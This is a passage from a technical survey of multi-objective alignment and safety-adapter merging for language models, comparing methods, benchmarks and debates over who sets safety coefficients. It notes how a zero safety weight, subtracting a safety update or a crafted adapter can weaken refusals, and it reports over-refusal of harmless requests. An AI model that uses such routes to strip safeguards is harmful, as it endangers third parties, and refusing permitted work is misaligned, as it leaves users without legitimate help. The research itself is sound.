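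4. To serve a user, convert their preference weights into target scores and put those in the prompt.

With N objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 1/N gets the highest score in the data as its target. An objective with a smaller weight μᵢ gets

target = min + Nμᵢ(max − min)

Suppose scores run from −2 to 2, and a user wants weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. The targets are then 2 for helpfulness and −0.4 for safety.

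Setting the safety weight to zero makes the target the lowest safety score in the data, which prompts the model for an answer as harmful as the worst training example. A separately trained helpfulness adapter is less extreme, because its reward leaves out safety but doesn't favour harm. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could set harmful targets and recommend extra checks and filters.

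In the 2024 Rewards-in-Context paper's tests on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data with Llama-2 7B, Rewards-in-Context had a better Pareto front than MORLHF, which in turn beat a rewarded soup. Training Rewards-in-Context took 54 to 153 GPU hours, depending on how many times step 3 was repeated, compared with 623 for the soup and 1,477 for five MORLHF models. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because a 2026 comparison reversed the ranking of Rewards-in-Context and soups.

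### Preference weights inside the adapter

Panacea puts the preference weights into the adapter itself. Zhong and colleagues used a form of LoRA that learns each update as a set of SVD components, and made the user's weights the strengths of some of them:

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ + s(μₕuₕvₕᵀ + μₛuₛvₛᵀ)

The first eight components are the same for every user. The last two belong to helpfulness (subscript h) and safety (subscript s), and the scale s in front of the bracket is learned separately for each matrix. For every batch, the training program draws random preference weights, inserts them and maximises the objectives, weighted the same way. After training, a developer only has to insert the weights a user wants. Each objective has only one component of its own per matrix, but the model is trained on the intermediate balances, which a soup reaches only by averaging.

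Panacea's advantage over soups in 2024 tests depended on the training algorithm. With reinforcement learning on the BeaverTails safety data, Panacea's hypervolume (higher is better) was 915 against 517 for soups on a LLaMA-1 model, and 840 against 519 on a Llama 2 model. With DPO, the gap was small, at 0.322 against 0.319 on the LLaMA-1 model and 0.337 against 0.318 on the Llama 2 model. The DPO test measured how accurately the models ranked pairs of existing answers, not the quality of what they wrote.

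Conditional Language Policy (CLP), another method from 2024, also trains across many weightings. It keeps several copies of some parameters and mixes them according to the preference weights. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) places this mixing in the attention layers. CLP's developers also tried writing the weights in the prompt, and found this version sensitive to which weights they sampled during training.

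Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, developed LambdaMix, which has the same form as a soup of two LoRA adapters:

W = W₀ + (α/r)(μₕBₕAₕ + μₛBₛAₛ)

The difference is in the training, where the adapters learn from answers they produce together. At each step, the program picks preference weights, mixes the adapters in those proportions and has the mixed model write a group of answers. It scores the answers on both objectives, combines the normalised scores with the same weights and updates both adapters.

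On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.874 (higher is better). The next-best method, the prompt-based version of CLP, had 0.776, so no merge of separately trained adapters, including plain averages, TIES and DARE, scored higher than that. LambdaMix also beat the merges on three other models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, though HoE, the system of adapters and routers, did better on Olmo 3 7B. LambdaMix needed 32,000 training answers, half as many as two separate runs. The Safe RLHF reward and cost models used for scoring also guided the training.

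### Which preferences to train on

A model trained across many weightings may still do badly on some of them. Lee and colleagues showed this in October 2026 by training with three fixed distributions of preference weights. Sampling mostly near equal weights was the best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness and the worst for humour against helpfulness.

Their own method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. The preference weights appear in the prompt as an instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The program draws these weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter αᵢ per objective. High, equal values of α concentrate the samples near equal weights, and values below 1 concentrate them near the extremes. Before each PPO update, the program changes every parameter by

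αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−ηgᵢ)

where gᵢ estimates how much the average weighted score would rise if αᵢ rose, and η sets the step size. The distribution therefore shifts towards the preferences on which the model currently scores worst.

Lee and colleagues also included MAESTRO, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea in their comparison of rewarded and bone soups on harmlessness and helpfulness, again using LoRA. Higher values are better for every measure except GPU hours.

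| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Weighted reward at the worst setting | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone soup | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | At least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO outperformed both soups and took half the training time. The soups had higher hypervolumes than Rewards-in-Context and Panacea, the opposite of what the developers of those two methods reported in 2024. Lee and colleagues had no stake in how the soups compared with those two methods, and they used the same base model and data for every method. But they had to write their own version of Panacea, which may not work as well as the original.

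They also rescored the answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Rewards-in-Context had apparently learned more about what particular reward models score highly than about what makes an answer helpful or harmless.

Prompt instructions may also work for objectives the model was not trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the instruction. The model covered most of a front for humour and helpfulness, and its scores ranged four to five times as widely as the base model's did with the same instructions.

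### Mixing next-token distributions

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), also from 2024, leaves the separately trained models as they are. At every step, each model gives a probability to every possible next token. MOD combines these probabilities as a weighted product:

p(t) = πₕ(t)^μₕ · πₛ(t)^μₛ / Z

Here t is a candidate token, πₕ and πₛ are the helpfulness and safety models' probabilities for it given the text so far, and Z makes the results sum to 1. This is the same as taking a weighted average of the log-probabilities.

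The product comes from the solution to the KL-penalised problem that DPO also uses. The best model for reward r is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). For a weighted sum of two rewards, it is proportional to π₀ · exp((μₕrₕ + μₛrₛ)/β), which equals πₕ^μₕ · πₛ^μₛ up to a constant, because the weights sum to 1. If both models are optimal and share the same π₀ and β, the product of their probabilities for whole answers therefore gives exactly the model that MORLHF is trained to approximate. A soup has no such guarantee, even if both models in it are optimal. However, MOD applies the formula one token at a time, which is only an approximation because the normalising constant Z changes with the text so far.

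The next table compares the product with a plain average of the probabilities for a dangerous request, assuming equal weights and three plausible first words for the reply.

| First word | Helpfulness model | Safety model | Plain average | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| "Sorry" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| "Before" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The product favours words that are reasonably likely under both models. The probability of "Before", which could begin a cautious partial answer, rises from 9% to 32%.

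MOD's models must share a vocabulary, and MOD is slow because it runs all of them for every token. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that MOD generated 8.1 tokens per second with three adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 24.5 for the base model alone.

The methods also differ in what it takes to add an objective.

| Method | Training for helpfulness and safety | At inference | Adding an objective |
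|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | Two separate runs | One merged model | One new run |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model, fine-tuned in rounds | Target scores in the prompt | Score all the data again and retrain |
| Panacea | One run over many weightings | Weights inserted into the adapter | Retrain with another component |
| CLP | One run over many weightings | Parameter copies mixed by weight | Retrain with another copy |
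| LambdaMix | One run for both adapters | Adapters mixed by weight | Retrain all the adapters together |
| MAESTRO | One run over many weightings | Weights in the prompt | Retrain, though a new instruction may partly work |
| MOD | Two separate runs | Every model runs for every token | One new run, and slower answers |

Only soups and MOD let separate teams train the helpfulness and safety models independently.

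### The Swiss-Knife comparison

In September 2026, Karmakar and colleagues tested soups and MOD on Qwen2.5-7B with three LoRA adapters trained with DPO for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In their own system, Swiss-Knife, a smaller model generates seven possible continuations of the answer, and each adapter scores all seven instead of generating text. The system then compares the continuations in pairs and samples one of the stronger ones.

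They ran every method at seven settings: three with all the weight on one objective, three with half on each of two, and one with a third on each. A larger Qwen model scored answers to 120 prompts per setting. The table gives average scores, the number of settings on the method's own Pareto front, and a measure of the spacing between settings (lower means more even).

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Settings on the front | Spacing |
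|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 4 of 7 | 0.002 |
| Base model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 4 of 7 | 0.006 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 5 of 7 | 0.087 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.992 | 0.410 | 2 of 7 | 0.007 |

The soup had the most settings on its front but spaced them very unevenly. The number of settings means little, because the base model had four on the front even though the weights don't affect it and its scores differ between settings only by chance. The spacing was uneven partly because the soup's behaviour changed so much between settings. The safety adapter alone scored only 0.408 for quality, while most of the mixtures scored about 0.7. With a third of each adapter, the soup scored 0.709 for quality, 0.974 for safety and 0.669 for honesty, all within the range of the base model's scores, so averaging the three adapters had cancelled nearly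 all of their measurable effect.

MOD had the highest safety score because it refused 66.6% of the prompts, against 29.9% for the base model. This result probably doesn't represent the method fairly. With all the weight on helpfulness, both MOD and the soup should reduce to the helpfulness adapter alone and score about the same. But at that setting, the soup scored 0.714 for quality and 0.910 for safety, while MOD scored 0.363 and 0.992. MOD's quality stayed between 0.326 and 0.363 whatever the weights, which suggests a fault in the implementation.

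Swiss-Knife had the best quality and honesty, but it wrote only 2.1 tokens per second, about a twelfth of the base model's speed.

### Steerability

A method is steerable if changing a preference weight moves the model's behaviour in the expected direction and by a predictable amount. A good front doesn't guarantee this, since hypervolume ignores which weights produced which point. To measure steerability, a developer runs the model at a series of weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and compares the average scores. Karouzos and Aletras use two measures:

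- **Span** is the difference between the highest and lowest average score on an objective.
- **Reversals** are the steps at which an objective's weight rises but its score falls.

On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had spans of 1.93 for helpfulness and 1.98 for harmlessness, with one reversal in total. The prompt-based version of CLP had spans of only 0.30 and 0.38, with five reversals. When Karouzos and Aletras varied the adapters' shares during training but kept the rewards equally weighted, LambdaMix lost nearly all of its range. Its helpfulness span fell to 0.12, probably because every mixture was learning the same balance.

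A span can also be wide because some settings perform badly. On maths problems with formatting instructions, HoE's accuracy span on a 27-billion-parameter model was 0.77 and LambdaMix's was 0.48, but HoE's extra range was at the low end and its hypervolume was smaller.

Karmakar and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the score for it. A value of 1 means a higher weight always goes with a higher score, and 0 means no relationship. Swiss-Knife had the best average scores, but its correlation was only 0.21 over all three objectives, so it was barely adjustable. The same calculation on the soup's published scores gives 0.71 for quality, 0.95 for safety and 0.15 for honesty. Because there are only seven settings per objective, only the safety figure is strong evidence of a relationship.

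Even when the rank correlation is high, equal changes in weight can have unequal effects, as the soup's results with only the helpfulness and safety adapters show.

| Share of the safety adapter | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.998 |

The first half of the range brought 94% of the gain in safety and only 13% of the loss in quality. That loss could be due to chance, because the base model's quality varied by 0.049 between settings. The equal mixture also scored much better than the average of the two adapters, which is 0.561 for quality and 0.954 for safety. A developer could even out the control by measuring the scores at many shares and relabelling the scale so that each step changes behaviour by a similar amount.

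Unequal score scales can also make weights misleading. When Karmakar and colleagues turned off normalisation in Swiss-Knife, the harmlessness adapter's scores varied about six times as much as the honesty adapter's. By their calculation, equal weights then gave harmlessness 52% of the influence and honesty 9%. Honesty fell by 0.25, safety hardly changed, and the correlation between weights and scores dropped to about zero. MOD doesn't normalise its log-probabilities either, so a model that moved further from the starting point during training can have more influence than its weight alone would give it.

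Average scores can hide reversals on individual prompts. Karouzos and Aletras prompted LambdaMix about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined and offered ethical strategies, scoring 10.6 for harmlessness. With equal weights, it explained how false scarcity works and scored 5.8. With all the weight on helpfulness, it described misleading price comparisons, yet its harmlessness score rose to 7.8.

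## What happens to refusals and capabilities when a safety adapter is merged

Developers often want a model that is already good at reasoning, code or medicine to refuse dangerous requests as well. They can train a safety adapter on top of the finished model, or train the adapter separately and merge it with the update that gives the model its other skill. Training on the finished model lets the adapter adjust to what the model already does, whereas a merge combines two updates that were trained separately. Most of the evidence that safety can be added with little loss of capability comes from training on the finished model, while most of the evidence of loss comes from merging.

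### Adding refusals to a reasoning model

Training a reasoning model to refuse usually makes it worse at reasoning, a loss called the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that LoRA avoids most of this loss. They used two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, all of which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Each training example paired a harmful request with the thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. They compared training every weight for five epochs with training a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward blocks for ten.

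The adapters made the models about as safe as full-parameter training did, on the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and on BeaverTails. Full-parameter training lowered scores in competition maths (AIME), science (GPQA) and coding (HumanEval+ and MBPP+), while the adapters kept them close to the original level. With the adapters, the 14-billion-parameter model still lost a little on coding, and the Llama model lost a little on maths.

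Some of the apparent loss of coding ability after full-parameter training is over-refusal. The standard version of the coding tests begins each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script, which pushes the model to write one. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it hid refusals. Without it, the model given full-parameter training often refused to answer.

They explain LoRA's advantage with a simplified linear model. Refusal examples give training no reason to protect the directions that reasoning depends on, so full-parameter training can overwrite all of them. An adapter of rank r can change only r directions. If refusing needs rₛ of these, the other r − rₛ can still damage the old skill, but the loss is at most about

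C × (r − rₛ) / d

where C is the loss from forgetting the skill completely and d measures how many directions the skill is spread across. With four spare directions, the limit is 26% of C when d is 15.5 and 3% when d is 118.5. A safety adapter should therefore do least harm when refusing is simple and the skill to be preserved is complex.

This fits the finding that rank 1 was enough, whereas full-parameter training spread its changes over roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers. It may also explain why LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which follows instructions but isn't a reasoning model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning. But this model was also much smaller than the others, and they didn't test a reasoning model of the same size.

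### A plug-in adapter for ordinary assistants

Larger instruction-tuned models did much better. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three of them on 4,000 jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals), each paired with a safe answer. In some full-parameter runs, they added 12,000 general examples to protect other skills. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on the WildJailbreak test (lower is better) and the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU (higher is better).

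| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreaks | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Mistral-7B, jailbreaks | Mistral-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 18.3 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| Full-parameter, safety data only | 0.1 | 67.2 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Full-parameter, safety and general data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 15.3 | 63.4 | 29.4 | 55.5 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 | 69.5 | 0.5 | 53.5 | 7.2 | 53.4 |

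LoRA blocked more jailbreaks than full-parameter training on mixed data, and it needed no general examples. With LoRA, Qwen also kept nearly all of its maths performance, scoring 70.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 71.2% before training and 61.4% after full-parameter training on mixed data. Mistral lost more capability, with its MMLU score falling by 3.4 points.

The lowest MMLU scores are another case of over-refusal. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so a model that scores 6% or 9% is mostly not answering. Mou and colleagues read the answers of models that had every weight trained on safety data alone, and found that these models often refused harmless requests. The paper reports no over-refusal benchmark for the adapters.

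The type of training also mattered. Safety adapters trained with DPO rather than by imitating safe answers still let through 29.4% of jailbreaks on Qwen, 11.2% on Llama and 40.0% on Mistral. Many merging studies use safety adapters trained with DPO, so some of the weakness they report may have existed before the merge.

Mou and colleagues attribute the small loss of capability to near-orthogonality between the update and the original weights. They compared the main input directions of each update with the eight strongest input directions of the original weight matrix. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full-parameter training. But unrelated directions in a large layer score close to zero anyway, so the result shows only that the adapter avoids the strongest directions. It may still change the others, and the comparison did not measure overlap with another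 adapter. More convincing evidence comes from the models' internal states, which LoRA changed less than full-parameter training did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

A developer can also add safety in stages. Mou and colleagues split their jailbreaks into three groups by type and trained on one group after another. On Llama, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while the MMLU score dropped by less than a point. However, the jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, whereas real attackers would adapt to each new patch.

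### Merging with a separately trained update

In both studies, the researchers trained the safety adapter on the very model they then tested. Merging is harder, and either side can lose.

*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) compares ways to merge a safety adapter with an adapter that a user has trained for some task. The paper's own method removes the parts of the safety adapter that interfere with the task adapter. It reached a task accuracy of 77.5 and a harmfulness score of 8.4 (lower is better). SafeLoRA, which projects the task adapter onto directions associated with safety, scored 63.3 and 18.0. Some general methods, including task arithmetic and TIES, gave slightly less harmful models than the paper's method but lower task accuracy. The paper's method favours the task adapter, which is reasonable only because an earlier step limits how much harmful behaviour that adapter can learn.

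Correcting the task adapter can work better than adding a safety update to it. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (*CSULoRA*, 2026) trained adapters to follow detailed instructions, using data in which 5% of the examples were unsafe, and then tried several repairs. In the table, "instructions" is the instruction-following score, and "harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

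| Model | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | Llama-3.2-3B, harmful | Gemma-3-4B, instructions | Gemma-3-4B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| With the task adapter | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| Safety vector added | 66.5 | 5.2 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

Adding a safety vector, an update that moves the weights towards safer behaviour, restored most refusals but left both models worse at following instructions than before the task adapter. CSULoRA takes the difference between a safety-trained model and its base model, and treats the main directions of that difference as safe. It keeps the part of the task update that lies in those directions and shrinks the rest, with the largest parts shrinking most. A part as large as the safe part loses about half its strength.

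Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tried the safety vector at only one strength, and a lower strength might have reduced capabilities less. They also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases and didn't test over-refusal. SafeLoRA worked very well on Gemma but didn't help on Llama, so success on one base model is little evidence that a method will work on another.

A merge can also preserve refusals but destroy a medical skill. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned all the weights of two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small model. They trained one to refuse jailbreaks and the other to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm, then merged the two in equal shares.

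| Model | Correct grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The warning sign was the difference in size between the two updates. The refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update in every layer, probably in part because it was trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for grading. Comparing their directions would not have revealed a problem, because the updates were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011.

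Choudhary and colleagues consider size the main cause, but their follow-up test only partly supports this. When they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the plain average refused fewer jailbreaks (58.8%) but still graded only 10.5% of requests correctly. Halving the grading update may be enough to break that skill, regardless of which model it is averaged with. They didn't test other proportions, so this remains unknown. The scoring may also exaggerate the loss. The original model scored 0.3%, while random guesses would score about 25%, which suggests that it rarely gave a grade. The merged models' low scores may therefore reflect missing grades more than a reduced ability to recognise harm.

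Earlier warnings were mostly about losing safety. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe, as Choudhary and colleagues recount. The LoRI merges described earlier also lost refusals. A merge can therefore fail in either direction, and a developer can't tell which just from knowing that one adapter is for safety.

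### Suppressed behaviour can return

Merging adapters may also bring back behaviour that one of them had suppressed. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained two LoRA adapters for Qwen3-14B, one on medical text and one on medical instructions. The instruction adapter discouraged the model from writing out its reasoning. As the medical-text adapter's share of the merge grew, the model began writing out its reasoning again, even when the prompt forbade it. Performance didn't decline steadily as the shares changed.

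Zou reports that this leakage rises by a factor of 3 to 15, but that figure comes from comparing the medical-text adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of combining them. The training data may also have contained written-out reasoning, in which case the medical-text adapter could have taught the model this habit rather than uncovered an existing one.

Neither adapter was trained for safety, so the link to refusals is a hypothesis. It is plausible because refusal training also holds back answers that the base model could give, and reducing the safety adapter's share might bring them back. If behaviour changes unevenly, good results at safety shares of 0.4 and 0.6 don't guarantee a good result at 0.5, so a developer has to test the exact mixture that users will get.

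### Why average retention misleads

To compare losses across tasks, Tang and colleagues, in their work on predicting which adapters merge well, use retention, the part of an adapter's improvement that survives the merge:

retention = (merged score − base score) / (adapter's own score − base score)

A merged model can have high average retention and still refuse far fewer harmful requests than the safety adapter alone. Suppose a merge of five adapters retains 95% of the improvement over the base model on each of four capability tasks and 50% on refusals. The average is (4 × 95 + 50)/5 = 86%. If the base model refuses 40% of harmful requests and the safety adapter alone refuses 96%, the merged model refuses 40 + 0.5 × (96 − 40) = 68%. It fails to refuse 32% of harmful requests, eight times the safety adapter's 4%.

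A second merge that retains 84% on every task has a lower average but refuses 87% of harmful requests. A developer who picks the merge with the higher average gets a model that fails to refuse more than twice as many.

Worst-task retention is the lowest retention on any task. It is 50% for one merge and 84% for the other, which reverses their ranking. For the plain-average merge in the Gemma experiment, the formula gives 88% for refusals and 16% for grading, so the mean of 52% is far from both.

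Worst-task retention exaggerates losses when an adapter adds little. If a base model refuses 90% of harmful requests, the safety adapter raises this to 95%, and the merged model refuses 92.5%, retention is 50%, but the refusal rate has fallen by only 2.5 percentage points. Developers should look at refusal rates as well as retention.

Tang and colleagues report that plain averaging of five adapters retained 70.5% on average but only 58.3% on safety, the lowest of the five tasks. These figures also come from their simulator and pilot runs, and because they control how much the tasks overlap in the simulator, it can't establish that real safety adapters lose the most. They attribute the low safety figure to refusals depending on a few sensitive directions that other updates can easily overwrite. This is plausible, but in the Gemma experiment it was the refusals that survived.

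Tang and colleagues try to predict early whether merging adapters will cause problems. Their program examines each new adapter after the first 10% of its training, including its gradients and its effect on the model's internal states. If the program predicts that even the worst-affected task will retain at least 85% of its performance, it merges the adapters. Otherwise, it changes how much each adapter contributes, removes the conflicting parts or keeps the adapters separate behind a router. Tang and colleagues warn that merging can dilute safety, and they recommend that developers treat safety as a protected area and have a person approve each deployment.

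### Testing harmful compliance and over-refusal separately

Developers need to measure both harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests the model fulfils) and over-refusal (the share of harmless requests it refuses), because a model that refuses everything would score well on refusal retention alone. In the Gemma experiment, DARE with TIES refused more jailbreaks than any other merge, but it also refused 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original model. In the OR-Bench results described earlier, by contrast, merged models wrongly refused far less often than the original.

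The harmful set should include plain requests and jailbreaks. The harmless set should include ordinary tasks and requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. For a medical model, it should also include questions clinicians ask, such as what dose of a drug is lethal. The developer should run both sets on the model before the merge, the model with only the safety adapter, and the merged model to see where a change came from.

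To measure harmful compliance, a human or automated judge has to read each answer and decide whether it would help someone cause harm. Counting refusals isn't enough. The Gemma model trained to grade requests refused only 0.8% of jailbreaks, but it may have answered many of them with a grade, which is neither a refusal nor help with a crime.

Sample size limits what a good result can prove. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 310 requests in StrongREJECT, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that receives thousands of dangerous requests a day would give about ten harmful answers per thousand.

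With both measurements, a developer can set a limit for each, reject any merge that breaks either limit, and choose the most capable of the rest. The developer then doesn't have to decide how many points in maths make up for one dangerous answer, whereas averaging the scores fixes that number even if nobody chose it.

### Who sets the coefficients

Adjustable safety is one of the main attractions of merging, but changing the safety adapter's share can lower safety as well as raise it. Developers therefore have to decide whether users may change that share freely, within limits, or not at all.

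The simplest limit is a minimum share, like the one described earlier for MidPO's safety gate. But a number such as 0.4 means little by itself, because the effect of a share depends on the size of the update. In the Gemma experiment, a share of one half kept 88% of the refusal training because the refusal update was large. The same share of a smaller update might keep much less. It makes more sense to set a limit on harmful compliance first, then find the lowest share above which every tested setting stays within that limit. The developer has to repeat the search whenever they add or replace another adapter.

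The argument for a minimum safety setting is that the people who choose a low one are often not the people who get hurt. Someone who asks for help poisoning a neighbour may be satisfied with an unsafe model, and merging uses preference weights that reflect only what the user wants, not the neighbour's interests. Adapters can also cause harm themselves, since anyone can make one that weakens refusals. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) found that inspecting the weights gives only a coarse warning, which failed completely for adapters made by a different method.

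The first argument for user control is that over-refusal hinders legitimate work. A toxicologist, a novelist and a content moderator all have good reasons to discuss things that a cautious model avoids, and the developer can't foresee every such job. A fixed minimum restricts all of them because a few people misuse the model.

Supporters of user control can also argue that a limit on openly released weights protects nobody. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examines merges of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B chat models with their own base models. As the base model's share of the merge grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell to about the base model's level, while hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public.

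That argument doesn't extend to every merge. Combining a safety adapter with a strong chemistry or coding adapter may produce a model that can do far more damage than the public base model. The argument also doesn't apply to a hosted service, where the provider can enforce a safety minimum because users can't reach the weights. With open weights, anyone can subtract the safety update, so a minimum is only a default.

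For hosted services, the stronger case is for a minimum safety coefficient, because the provider can test it and the people who might be harmed can't change the setting themselves. But the minimum should cover only the harms that justify it. That is impossible with a single coefficient, because a user who lowers it to get a model that swears also gets one that is more willing to explain how to make a weapon. Separate adapters for different harms, like those that Campbell and colleagues trained for profanity, violence and other categories, would let a provider fix some coefficients and leave others to the user. Each extra adapter would increase the chance of interference, so the provider would have to test the fixed protections at every combination of settings it allows.
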